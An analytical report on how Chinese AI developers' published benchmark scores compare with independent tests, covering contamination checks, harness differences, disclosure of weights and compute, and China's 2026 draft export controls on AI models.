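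DeepSeek also explains how it calculated its model's Codeforces rating of 3206. Codeforces is a site for programming contests, where contestants lose points for wrong submissions. For each of 114 problems, DeepSeek had the model write 32 solutions, drew ten at random and submitted them in random order until one passed. It then gave the model the median score of the human contestants who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. The method is clear, but experts hired or chosen by the company built the tests that judged the solutions, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the rating.

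Some of DeepSeek's choices made its model look worse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well models complete tasks by typing commands, it published V4-Pro's score of 67.9 on the original tasks, although the model scored about 72.0 on a corrected subset. It also left several of its rivals' scores blank, saying their services had been too busy to respond. Those blanks don't show that the rivals performed worse.

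### Claims next to independent scores

The table compares each company's claim with an independent score for the same model and benchmark, where one is confirmed. The claims for Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.5 come from the ranking site Steel.dev. The claims for ByteDance and Xiaomi come from another ranking site, AI Stats, which attributes the ByteDance score to the company's official table. The Baidu score comes from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, a copy of a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Several of the models are closely related to those in the comparison set, because the exact flagship had no match. A dash means that no figure is confirmed, though one may exist.

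| Model | Benchmark | Company's score and settings | Independent score and settings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPQA Diamond | 90.1; most thorough mode | CAISI: 90; recommended settings | about 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 80.6; own harness, two tools, 500 steps | CAISI: 74; different harness, limited token budget | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench Verified | as above | Vals AI: 77.4; typed commands only | −3.2 |
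| Moonshot Kimi K2.6 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.2; settings unconfirmed | Vals AI: 76.2; typed commands only | −4.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.2; settings unconfirmed | SWE-bench maintainers: 75.8; typed commands only | −4.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | SWE-bench Verified | as above | Vals AI: 74.2; typed commands only | −6.0 |
| Tencent Hy4 preview | Tencent's blind test | 2.99 out of 4; Tencent's own experts | none confirmed | – |
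| ByteDance Seed 2.0 Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual | 71.7; settings unconfirmed | none confirmed | – |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0 | SWE-bench Pro | 59.5; in-house harness | none confirmed | – |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual | 71.7; settings unconfirmed | none confirmed | – |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro | SWE-bench Verified | – | Vals AI: 74.0; typed commands only | – |
| Ant Ling 3.0 Flash | SWE-bench Verified | – | Vals AI: 65.2; typed commands only | – |
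| Baidu ERNIE 5.0 | Intelligence Index | – | 29; index version unconfirmed | – |

Vals AI labels its entry only "DeepSeek V4", but the entry is probably the Pro model, since it cost far more per task than the Flash version on the same list.

A company's score should be checked against a test of the same version of the model. Steel.dev lists 79.0% as DeepSeek's score for V4-Flash, while Vals AI measured 88.8% for a July update of that model. Matching the two scores by model name alone would make it look as if DeepSeek had understated its score by almost ten points.

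### MiniMax-M2.5 on newer tasks

MiniMax-M2.5 is a reasonable model to test for contamination because it has the largest gap in Vals AI's runs. If a model has partly memorized a benchmark, its score should drop more than its rivals' scores on new tasks. The next table compares six models' scores from the SWE-bench Verified maintainers' runs with their scores on SWE-rebench's February 2026 tasks.

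| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, February | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.8 | 60.9 | 9.9 |
| GLM-5 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 10.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4 | 58.5 | 12.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8 | 52.5 | 23.3 |

A drop of about ten points could just mean that the new tasks are harder. MiniMax-M2.5 fell by about twice that, going from 5.0 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 to 6.3 points behind it. This is consistent with contamination or narrow training, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell slightly more.

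The evidence is also limited. The February round has 57 tasks, and the small standard errors that SWE-rebench reports appear to cover only the variation between runs, not the variation due to the choice of tasks. The choice of tasks alone gives each model's score a standard error of about 6.5 points. In January, with 48 tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 39.6%, according to AI-Radar, slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5 at 37.9%. In February, it was almost four points behind Kimi K2.5.

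Both models gained at least 15 points between the two rounds without any new training. SWE-rebench had changed the tasks, removed a limit of 80 steps and given the models the names of some functions that its tests would call. Scores from different months are therefore no more comparable than scores from different harnesses. New tasks protect against contamination, but only if they are newer than the model. SWE-rebench flags results where they are not, as with MiniMax-M2.7, which was released in March.

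### A startup's claim that shrank: DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek reported that V4-Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, almost level with the best American models, Gemini 3.1 Pro (80.6%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (80.8%). CAISI, the US government's testing center, checked the model in April 2026, running the weights on its own cloud chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check its setup, it first reproduced the company's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

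On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured a score of 74%. It says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, harness and token budget. But CAISI tested every model under those conditions, and Opus 4.6 lost only about two points.

The token budget may explain much of the difference. CAISI allowed 500,000 tokens per task, by a weighted count. Vals AI set no such cap, and in its runs V4 used about 2 million tokens per task and Opus 4.6 about 1.2 million. The two counts use different units, but any token budget hurts a model more if it needs more tokens to reach an answer. Vals AI found V4 only 0.8 points behind Opus 4.6, so DeepSeek's claim that the two models are about equal on this benchmark holds when V4 can use as many tokens as it needs.

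CAISI ran eight other tests, and V4-Pro did much worse on some of them.

| Test | Subject | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 96% | 94% |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96% | 95% |
| FrontierScience | science | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond | science | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | programming | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | cyberattack | 32% | 46% |
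| PortBench | programming | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% |

In mathematics and science, V4-Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6. It trailed by 16 points on PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another language, and by 17 on ARC-AGI-2. Only these two tests have questions that are not public, so contamination or training aimed at public benchmarks could explain the pattern. But CAISI had no private test of mathematics or science, so the pattern could also arise because V4-Pro is better at those subjects than at long programming jobs and puzzles.

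CAISI then combined the results into a single measure of ability. It assumed that model i solves task j with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. It fitted these values to all the results and converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro came out at 800 and Opus 4.6 at 999. If V4-Pro has an even chance of solving some task, Opus 4.6 therefore has a chance of about 75%.

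On this measure V4-Pro was close to GPT-5, which was eight months old, and CAISI concluded that V4-Pro trailed the American frontier by about that long. The result depends on CAISI's decision to count its five subjects equally, which gave ARC-AGI-2 alone as much weight as the three mathematics tests together. A company that mostly needs help with mathematics would find a much smaller gap. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and DeepSeek, like any developer writing about its own model, may not have.

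It is unconfirmed whether DeepSeek has publicly answered CAISI. DeepSeek had already conceded part of the point in its own report, where it estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best models in reasoning by about three to six months and wrote that the model was slightly worse than leading closed models at agent tasks. CAISI's criticism therefore applies more to DeepSeek's table of scores, read alone, than to what the company wrote about them.

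### A giant's claim that nobody can repeat: Tencent's Hy4 preview

Tencent promoted its Hy4 preview with results from its own test. The model scored 2.99 out of 4, against 2.94 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 2.92 for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, according to The News International's *Tencent's Hy4 AI model beats rivals in coding tests* (2026). The test's strengths are that the judges had relevant expertise and did not know which model had produced which answer, and that the tasks were private, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

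The lead over Kimi K3 is only 0.05 points, however. With 203 tasks, that is at least twice the standard error only if the per-task gap between the two models' marks has a standard deviation below about 0.36 points. Human judgments of two different programs on a four-point scale would probably vary more than that. The three models are best treated as tied, which would still be a good result for a model with less than a third of Kimi K3's parameters.

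The test may also favor Tencent's model in ways that blinding can't remove. In a January 2026 panel transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said the company's advantage was access to the real development and debugging work of its thousands of engineers. If Tencent trained Hy4 on such work and then had its own experts set and judge similar tasks, Hy4 would have had an advantage over rivals that weren't trained on it. That is a good way to build a tool for Tencent's staff, but the score may not reflect how well the model would perform at other companies.

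Reviewers were more reserved about the preview. Jing Daily's *Tencent touts new AI model it claims outperforms Z.AI, Moonshot* reported "a messier story" in third-party benchmarks. The technology site ifanr tried the preview on programming and office tasks and judged it still some way behind the state of the art.

Independent scores for the model's predecessor, Hy3, are also mixed:

- Dataconomy's *Hy3-preview (Reasoning)* gives the April preview 41.9 on an Intelligence Index. If this is Artificial Analysis's index from that spring, the preview was about 12 points behind Kimi K2.6.
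- Design for Online's *Tencent* gives the same preview only 33.7, citing Artificial Analysis but not the reasoning mode. A difference in thinking time could account for the eight points.
- 0dev's *Tencent's Hy3 Ranks #5 Among Open-Weight Models in Agent Arena* reports that Hy3 came fifth among open-weight models in one ranking by Arena.ai (formerly LMArena) and second in another, for building web pages.

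None of these scores settles the claim about Hy4, which is more than twice as large as Hy3.

Tencent's leaders respond to unfavorable rankings by saying that public leaderboards are a poor measure. Yao has repeatedly said that Tencent cares more about how a model performs in real use than about training it to climb rankings, ifanr reported. Tencent says in the principles it published with the Hy3 preview that it is "actively stepping away" (Futu's translation) from leaderboards that are easily gamed. It prefers to test models with questions it writes itself, recent exams, human judges and trials in its products.

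BestHub's *Hy3 Preview* states the same principle more mildly, saying that Tencent supplements public leaderboards with these tests. That is closer to what the company does. The article also describes strong results on several public science and mathematics benchmarks, and in November Tencent announced that Hy4 ranked among the world's leading open-source models. Tencent once advertised such results without reservation. An undated post, Tencent Tech's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Model Tops CLUE Leaderboard with Record Score*, celebrates a score of 80.888 on a Chinese-language benchmark.

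Yao's objection to leaderboards is sound, and the gaps between DeepSeek-V4's scores on public and private tests support it. But outsiders can't check a private test. Tencent could reduce the problem by publishing a sample of the 203 tasks with the judges' marks, or by paying an outside group to repeat the comparison.

### Are the giants' models tested less often?

The giants appear much less often than the startups in the independent coding tests. Vals AI's leaderboard has 13 entries from the three startups and three from the six giants, two from Xiaomi and one from Ant. SWE-rebench's February ranking includes five models from the startups and none from the giants. The DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models that CAISI evaluated also come from startups.

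Timing explains some of the absences. Tencent released the Hy4 preview on August 28, four days before the last update to Vals AI's leaderboard. But timing doesn't explain the absence of LongCat-2.0, whose weights had been available since the end of June. Cost probably isn't the reason either. At Vals AI's reported prices, running all 500 tasks cost about $10 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and about $380 for Kimi K3. Testers probably choose the models their readers ask about, as they seem to do when testing safety.

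Broader rankings cover more of the giants. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Kimi K2.6 tie for first among open-weight models with 54 points, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 52. Xiaomi's result is the best independent one for any giant here and puts it level with the startups. On the copied list, ERNIE 5.0 scored 29, close to the 30 scored by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which was released at about the same time.

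Outside researchers have also tested ByteDance's models. Jiang, Lu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong assessed 37 Chinese and American models released up to September 2025. They found that OpenAI's GPT models led in reasoning about images and text, and that ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro was competitive. The study supports ByteDance's general reputation but doesn't check any of the company's published scores.

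Independent sites sometimes publish scores they have not measured themselves. Artificial Analysis's *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) has a chart that includes ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking, with a note that Artificial Analysis estimated some results from company claims. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of language models, also records Artificial Analysis's estimates while its tests are pending.

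Ranking sites also make mistakes. Some credit Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro to MiniMax, presumably because the names look alike, and so attribute the strongest independent result to a startup instead of a giant. AI Stats lists the same coding score of 71.7% for MiMo-V2-Pro and for MiMo-V2-TTS, whose name suggests a text-to-speech model.

Changes to an index can mislead readers in the same way. MiniMax-M3 scored 54.7 in June, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*, and the larger M4 scored 47 in December. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5.0 of the index, which gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability, so the lower score does not necessarily mean M4 is worse. Comparisons within one version are safer. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is third on Artificial Analysis' current test of professional tasks, the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, with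 1856 points, ten behind the leader. On the usual scale for such ratings, a ten-point gap means the leader would win about 51% of direct comparisons. This supports Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro is among the best models, but it does not confirm any particular score in the company's launch post.

### Company type, openness or the benchmark?

If Chinese companies exaggerated their scores more than others did, their models' scores should drop more when all models are tested with the same harness. Eight models allow a rough test of this. The company-reported scores come from Steel.dev, except Claude Opus 4.6's, which comes from DeepSeek's table.

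| Model | Company's score | Vals AI | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 78.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.6 | 77.4 | 3.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.2 | 76.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 75.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 78.8 | 73.4 | 5.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 6.0 |

All eight scores fell, so most of the drop probably comes from the plainer harness and from companies' habit of publishing scores from their best setup. The four Chinese models lost about 4.7 points on average and the four American ones 2.7. If the labels "Chinese" and "American" were assigned at random, a gap at least this large would appear in 6 of the 70 possible arrangements, or about 9%, so this is weak evidence of a real difference between the groups. The gap could also reflect how well each model works with only typed commands.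 DeepSeek, for example, had also given its model a file editor.

The table is even less useful for comparing giants with startups. It includes only one model from a large Chinese technology company, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus, whose drop is between those of Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.5. None of the six giants has a matched pair of scores, so the reliability of their scores is unknown.

The kind of benchmark makes a clearer difference to whether a score holds up. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond almost exactly. A model answers those questions in one go, without tools, so testers have little to set up differently. For SWE-bench Verified, testers have to choose a harness, a step limit and a token budget, and three sets of testers got 80.6, 77.4 and 74 from what was probably the same model. Readers can therefore trust any company's score on a question-and-answer test more than its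 score on agent tasks, unless the questions have leaked into the training data.

Open weights make a score easier to check but don't guarantee that anyone will check it. CAISI could run V4-Pro on its own machines, so DeepSeek could not have served it a better version than the one it released. Anyone could do the same with LongCat-2.0. ByteDance launched Seed 2.0 Pro without releasing the weights, so a tester would have to use the company's service and trust that it runs the same model as the one with the published scores.

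## Why do some companies publish more than others?

The comparison set shows little sign that giants publish more than startups, although a common explanation is that giants can publish because they earn their money elsewhere, while startups have to protect what they sell. Developers wrote a full technical report for 8 of the 12 listed releases from giants and 6 of the 9 from startups, two-thirds in both cases. Among the nine newest flagships listed, only Baidu's and ByteDance's came with no weights released or promised. Both companies are giants, but so are the developers of six of the nine flagships, and two flagships picked at random would both come from giants 42% of the time (15 of 36 possible pairs).

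Differences in disclosure are easier to see within each group than between the giants and the startups. ByteDance did not release the weights of either of its listed flagships and described the newer one only in a model card, though it has released a smaller open model, Seed-OSS-36B. Ant and Meituan released the weights of all their listed models. Ant also published the speed, memory and price of its training chips, and Meituan published the share of training time it lost to faults. Among the startups, DeepSeek's technical report for V4 covers token counts and unstable training, while MiniMax introduced M3 with a model card and a paper on one component.

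A useful explanation has to cover the differences within each group, such as those between ByteDance and Meituan or between DeepSeek and MiniMax, as well as the differences between the giants and the startups. It also has to treat model weights and the detail in reports separately, because companies often publish one without the other.

### Income from other businesses

The startups have released the weights for eight of their nine listed models and promised them for the ninth, while the giants have fully released the weights for eight of their twelve. This contradicts the prediction that the giants would release more because outside income makes openness easier. The same reasoning also predicts that each company will keep back whatever it sells.

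The evidence fits the second prediction better. Graylin and colleagues report that text models and general assistants earn little in China, while consumers and businesses there pay for video generation. MiniMax opened its text models in 2025 but kept its video models closed. Tencent, which makes its money mainly from games and messaging, gave away its video model, HunyuanVideo. According to Interconnects, this was one of the two releases Tencent's laboratory was best known for.

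Low income from text also helps explain why startups can release their text models. A company loses little at home by giving away a model that few people there pay for. It has more to lose abroad, since Graylin and colleagues describe foreign demand as the laboratories' main source of growth, but most foreign customers can't run a flagship model themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 8 bits each the weights alone would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most users will therefore pay a host to run the model, and the developer only has to compete with other hosts for their business.

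DeepSeek is a startup that doesn't have to sell access to its models. Interconnects wrote in 2025 that the company had put few resources into its chatbot or its paid service. Graylin and colleagues say it has no conventional business model, is now partly state-owned, and owes its valuation to its standing as a national champion.

ByteDance is the clearest counterexample among the giants. It earns a great deal from TikTok and Douyin, yet it restricts access to its flagship models' weights more than the other five do. Meituan's chief executive has said that its models exist to support its main business, which fits this explanation, but ByteDance could truthfully say much the same.

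The giants divide more clearly by whether they run a large public cloud. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance all sell access to models through such clouds, and each has withheld the weights of at least one listed flagship. Ant, Xiaomi and Meituan don't run such clouds and have withheld none. If three of the six giants had withheld weights at random, there would have been a 1 in 20 chance that they were the three cloud companies. That figure overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after the pattern was known. Ant is also a less clear case, since its affiliate Alibaba has a very large cloud. Still, the pattern suggests that selling model access matters more than how much a company earns from other things.

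### Latecomers and reputation

A company that enters the field late has few users and little standing with researchers, and giving away a good model is a quick way to gain more of both. This explanation predicts that new entrants will publish freely and become more guarded once they are established.

The entrants mostly behave as predicted. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares companies entering from other industries to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash building their own language models from scratch. Xiaomi and Meituan, the obvious counterparts of Apple and DoorDash, both released their first large models openly. According to Interconnects, the startups Moonshot and StepFun switched from closed to open releases after DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

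Interconnects says the same of MiniMax, but MiniMax published its first open text model, MiniMax-01, in mid-January 2025, several days before R1 came out. It may have been responding to DeepSeek-V3, released the previous December, or it may have decided independently. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said in a January interview that if he could choose again, he would have released models openly from the first day.

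DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the fullest account of the reputational motive in an interview in July 2024. He said that the company gives up little through open releases and papers, that researchers feel rewarded when others build on their work, and that openness earns respect and helps attract people. He also argued that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage. Liang was trying to hire researchers at the time, so he had reason to present DeepSeek as a place where they could publish. His remarks are good evidence of how he wanted the company to look, but they don't explain why DeepSeek, still under Liang, later left the compute figures out of its V4 report.

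There is little direct evidence about how openness affects recruiting. Nobody has compared hiring at these companies before and after they opened their models, and a successful release makes a company attractive to recruits whether or not the model is open.

Companies can also build a reputation without releasing open weights. Interconnects says ByteDance's papers attract a lot of attention, though it was unclear in 2025 whether the company would ever release a major model. ByteDance can therefore get much of the benefit from papers on particular methods while keeping its flagship for paying customers. Tencent was only partly open with its early language models, and their strict licenses dampened interest, especially as developers could find similar performance elsewhere.

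DeepSeek fits this explanation least well. By 2026 it was one of the best-known AI companies in the world and had the least need for publicity, yet it released V4's weights and plans to remain open. It may care more about catching up with American developers than about its position among Chinese ones. If so, all nine companies are latecomers, and the explanation can't show why some publish more than others.

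### Clouds and chips

Companies that rent out computers or make chips gain when developers use models that run well on their hardware, so they are likely to publish weights and talk about domestic chips.

Chip makers value open models. Graylin and colleagues report that at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Moore Threads, MetaX, Huawei and others displayed clusters labeled as ready for leading Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and MiniMax. These chip makers were advertising with other companies' work. Interconnects judged that Huawei released its own Pangu models mostly to show what its chips could do.

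This motive explains some written disclosures very well, including Baidu's publicity for its subsidiary's chips and Meituan's for training on domestic ones.

The three giants with large cloud businesses are the ones that have withheld the weights of their flagship models, so having a cloud business is a poor explanation for releasing weights. Alibaba, whose cloud division makes the Qwen models, has become more closed with some of them. Leaders of other laboratories told Graylin's group that they saw this as a business decision. A cloud company earns money when customers run open models on its machines, but it may earn more from a good model that customers can't get anywhere else.

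Ant is a counterexample of another kind. By leaving its chips unnamed, it passed up a chance to advertise any Chinese suppliers.

### Reasons for secrecy

A leading company has more methods worth copying and gets closer attention from rivals, governments and courts. So a company will probably become vaguer about its data and hardware as it advances, even if it keeps releasing weights.

The distillation dispute gives companies a reason to say less about post-training data. By July 2026, senior US officials had said they would investigate Chinese developers over the alleged copying of American models and might impose sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied that the United States was stigmatizing Chinese companies on groundless pretexts. A developer may see little benefit in listing every model whose outputs it used, including those it was allowed to use, because investigators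 could use the list to find leads.

A company might also leave its hardware out of a report to protect a foreign partner that gives it access to chips, whether or not the arrangement is lawful. Graylin and colleagues write that the most advanced Chinese models still depend largely on Nvidia's newest chips, which developers access through partners abroad. They also report an allegation that Moonshot used such chips in Southeast Asia.

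The best evidence for this explanation is that DeepSeek's V4 report describes engineering methods in detail but doesn't give training compute. If DeepSeek mainly feared that competitors would copy it, it would have had more reason to leave out the methods. The missing numbers would be less useful to a rival engineer than to an official who wants to know which chips the company had, or to a journalist writing about the cost.

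Moonshot is the strongest evidence that a leading company under suspicion doesn't have to stop publishing. It was already near the frontier and had been accused of distillation when it published its long report on K3 along with the weights.

Investors could encourage companies to disclose more or less. MiniMax's shares jumped when it launched M4 with only a post, so investors didn't wait for a technical report. But they also want evidence that a company's technology is its own, and a detailed report can supply some.

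### Signals from the state

Chinese leaders have encouraged open AI for years. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that government support has contributed substantially to the growth of open-weight models, but that other factors also played a role. If companies follow official signals, they should release more when leaders praise openness and less when officials stress security.

Chinese leaders usually encourage openness and stress security at the same time. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that the world must encourage open source and sharing. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi next spoke about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. Under China's rules on generative AI, the state also gives equal emphasis to development and security. A company could therefore cite the speech to justify either disclosing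 or withholding information about its models.

Lab leaders told Graylin's group that same month that the government was not pressing them to close their models, and the group concluded that openness was more a commercial choice than a political one. Chinese executives have good reason to tell foreign visitors that they face no such pressure, whether or not it is true. Complaining about the government could get them into trouble at home, and admitting that it directs them could lose them customers abroad.

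The effect of state ownership on disclosure could vary by company. According to Graylin and colleagues, central and local governments both want shares in startups, but companies that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there. DeepSeek accepted some state ownership, but it has so far kept its weights open and intends to continue.

Official encouragement may help explain why China has so many open models, but it reaches all nine companies, so it can't by itself explain why Meituan releases its flagship model and ByteDance doesn't.

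### The 2026 export controls

By June 2026, Chinese officials had begun discussing limits on foreign access to advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). The commerce ministry led the talks, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

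On October 16, the government published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce said it had taken the advice of major companies beforehand, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). 玉渊谭天's *谭谈："中国AI禁令"是怎么回事*, a post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, quotes lawyers who took part in the discussions. They said officials had kept adjusting the AI entries since the first draft and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. The account has an interest in presenting the process as cooperative, but the generous exemptions for open releases are consistent with its version.

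Concern about losing technology also had a recent cause. *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* (荣, 2026) connects the draft to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. The case was about who would own a company, so it explains the government's interest in transfers better than it explains any limit on publishing.

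Under the draft, a large model counts as restricted technology if it meets any one of several conditions. 荣 lists at least 10²⁶ computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, and ranking among the world's ten most capable models. A model trained on data the state classes as "important" is also restricted, and the draft prohibits exporting a model trained on "core" data, whatever its size.

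The computing threshold is far above what these companies appear to use. By the usual formula, pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, a tenth of the threshold. A model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters would have to train on about 340 trillion tokens to reach it. The parameter threshold is much easier to cross because every expert in a model counts toward it, including those that a given token doesn't use.

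| Model | Total parameters | Weights | Likely treatment of the model under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | released | over the size limit, but exempt as already public |
| MiniMax-M4 | 2.74 trillion | promised | over the size limit; automatic license for open release |
| ERNIE 5.0 | over 2 trillion | closed | over the size limit; license needed to install it on most servers abroad |
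| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | released | in the top ten, but exempt as already public |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | released | under the size limit; exempt as already public in any case |

The rows for K3, ERNIE 5.0 and V4-Pro follow 荣's reading, and the other two apply the same rules.

The draft changes little for weights in the short run. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the controls would not cover technology already public through open release or academic papers. New open releases would get automatic licenses, which the ministry says should let companies export almost as soon as they apply. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) confirms that foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces.

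The draft is in one respect stricter on closed models than on open ones. Baidu would need an ordinary license to install ERNIE 5.0 on a foreign customer's own servers, though it could get an automatic one for servers in its own cloud abroad. A company that posted its model's weights publicly would also get an automatic license, even though it would have no control over who used them.

A temporary registration requirement has applied since October 16. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which also covers exports already under way. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22. Moonshot released the K3.1 Pro weights in early November and Tencent released the Hy4 weights later that month, so registration did not stop open releases.

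The public comment period ended on November 15, and it is unconfirmed whether the ministries have issued final rules. Although the license is automatic, officials could make it harder to get. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is showing it can shut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so.

The July reports of possible restrictions seemed to contradict what laboratory leaders said. Graylin and colleagues offered three explanations: the laboratories didn't yet know about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights. The October draft best fits the third explanation.

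The effect on written reports is harder to predict. Publishing a report could help a company, because methods already in academic papers are exempt. But the ministry's examples of exports that qualify for automatic licenses include open-sourcing and joint research abroad, and don't mention publishing a new paper about a restricted method. A company's lawyers might want to know whether such a paper qualifies before the company publishes a detailed report.

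The thresholds also mean that some ordinary disclosures could be evidence that a model is restricted. Anyone can count the parameters of an open model, but only the developer knows exactly how much computing it used and what data it trained on. A closed-model developer that published those figures could be showing that its model is restricted. The same applies to agents, which 荣 says become restricted if, for example, they can choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy, a score that companies would otherwise want to advertise. None of the nine companies is known to have dropped a figure for this reason, and they could report the figures to the ministry without publishing them. Reports in 2027 will show whether companies stop disclosing compute, data sources and agent scores.

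### Three companies that changed

Comparing the same company at different times removes some of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies. Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax have all changed enough to make this useful.

Baidu is the clearest example, having moved from defending closed models to releasing open weights. In April 2024 its chief executive, Robin Li, argued that open models would fall further behind, and that closed ones had a real business model that could pay for chips and talented staff. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, he told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much opening the best models can help people adopt them. Baidu released the ERNIE 4.5 weights that June.

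Competition from DeepSeek can explain the timing of the change. Baidu's reliance on search advertising and its ownership of a cloud and a chip company can't, because they were in place both before and after it. Executives' stated reasons deserve caution, since each of Li's two statements presented Baidu's policy at the time as the one that made business sense. Baidu also didn't keep to the new policy for its largest model, ERNIE 5.0. It wrote a technical report for the model, but the weights were still closed in October 2026.

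DeepSeek changed in the other direction, disclosing less in its reports while keeping its weights open. Its score for pretraining disclosure has fallen over successive releases, and compute is the most conspicuous detail that V3's report included and V4's left out. Secrecy about politically sensitive facts fits this pattern better than a general retreat from openness. But within about 18 months DeepSeek became famous, faced accusations from American companies, started working with Huawei's chips and became partly state-owned. The order of events between V3 and V4 doesn't show which of these mattered, or whether the team was just in a hurry.

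MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. If investors made it more secretive, its documents should become thinner after that date.

| Date | Release | What MiniMax published |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | MiniMax-01 | weights, technical report |
| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | weights, technical report |
| October 2025 | MiniMax-M2 | weights, no technical report at the time |
| January 2026 | stock-market listing | prospectus with research spending |
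| May 2026 | M2 series | technical report, including experiments that failed |
| June 2026 | MiniMax-M3 | weights, card, paper on one component |
| December 2026 | MiniMax-M4 | launch post, weights promised |

MiniMax's first thin release came three months before its stock market listing, and one of its most candid reports came four months after, so the listing is unlikely to have caused a sudden change in disclosure. Plans to list could still have had an effect earlier, because Interconnects noted in mid-2025 that MiniMax was already preparing to go public and promoting its consumer products heavily. M2's report also arrived seven months late, so reports for M3 and M4 may still be published.

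### Which explanations have the most support?

The best-supported reason for releasing weights is the wish to gain users and reputation. It explains the behavior of Meituan and Xiaomi as new entrants, is consistent with Moonshot's change of course, and explains the timing of Baidu's change. Executives' statements also support it, but they are weaker evidence.

The second-ranked explanation is that outside pressure leads companies to withhold details about chips, compute and post-training data. This closely fits DeepSeek's V4 report, but no other case fits as well, and Moonshot's K3 report is evidence against any strong version of the explanation.

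Cloud and chip interests are the third most important explanation for the differences in disclosure. They explain why Baidu and Meituan advertise domestic hardware. But among the giants, the evidence suggests that cloud owners withhold model weights to protect what they sell.

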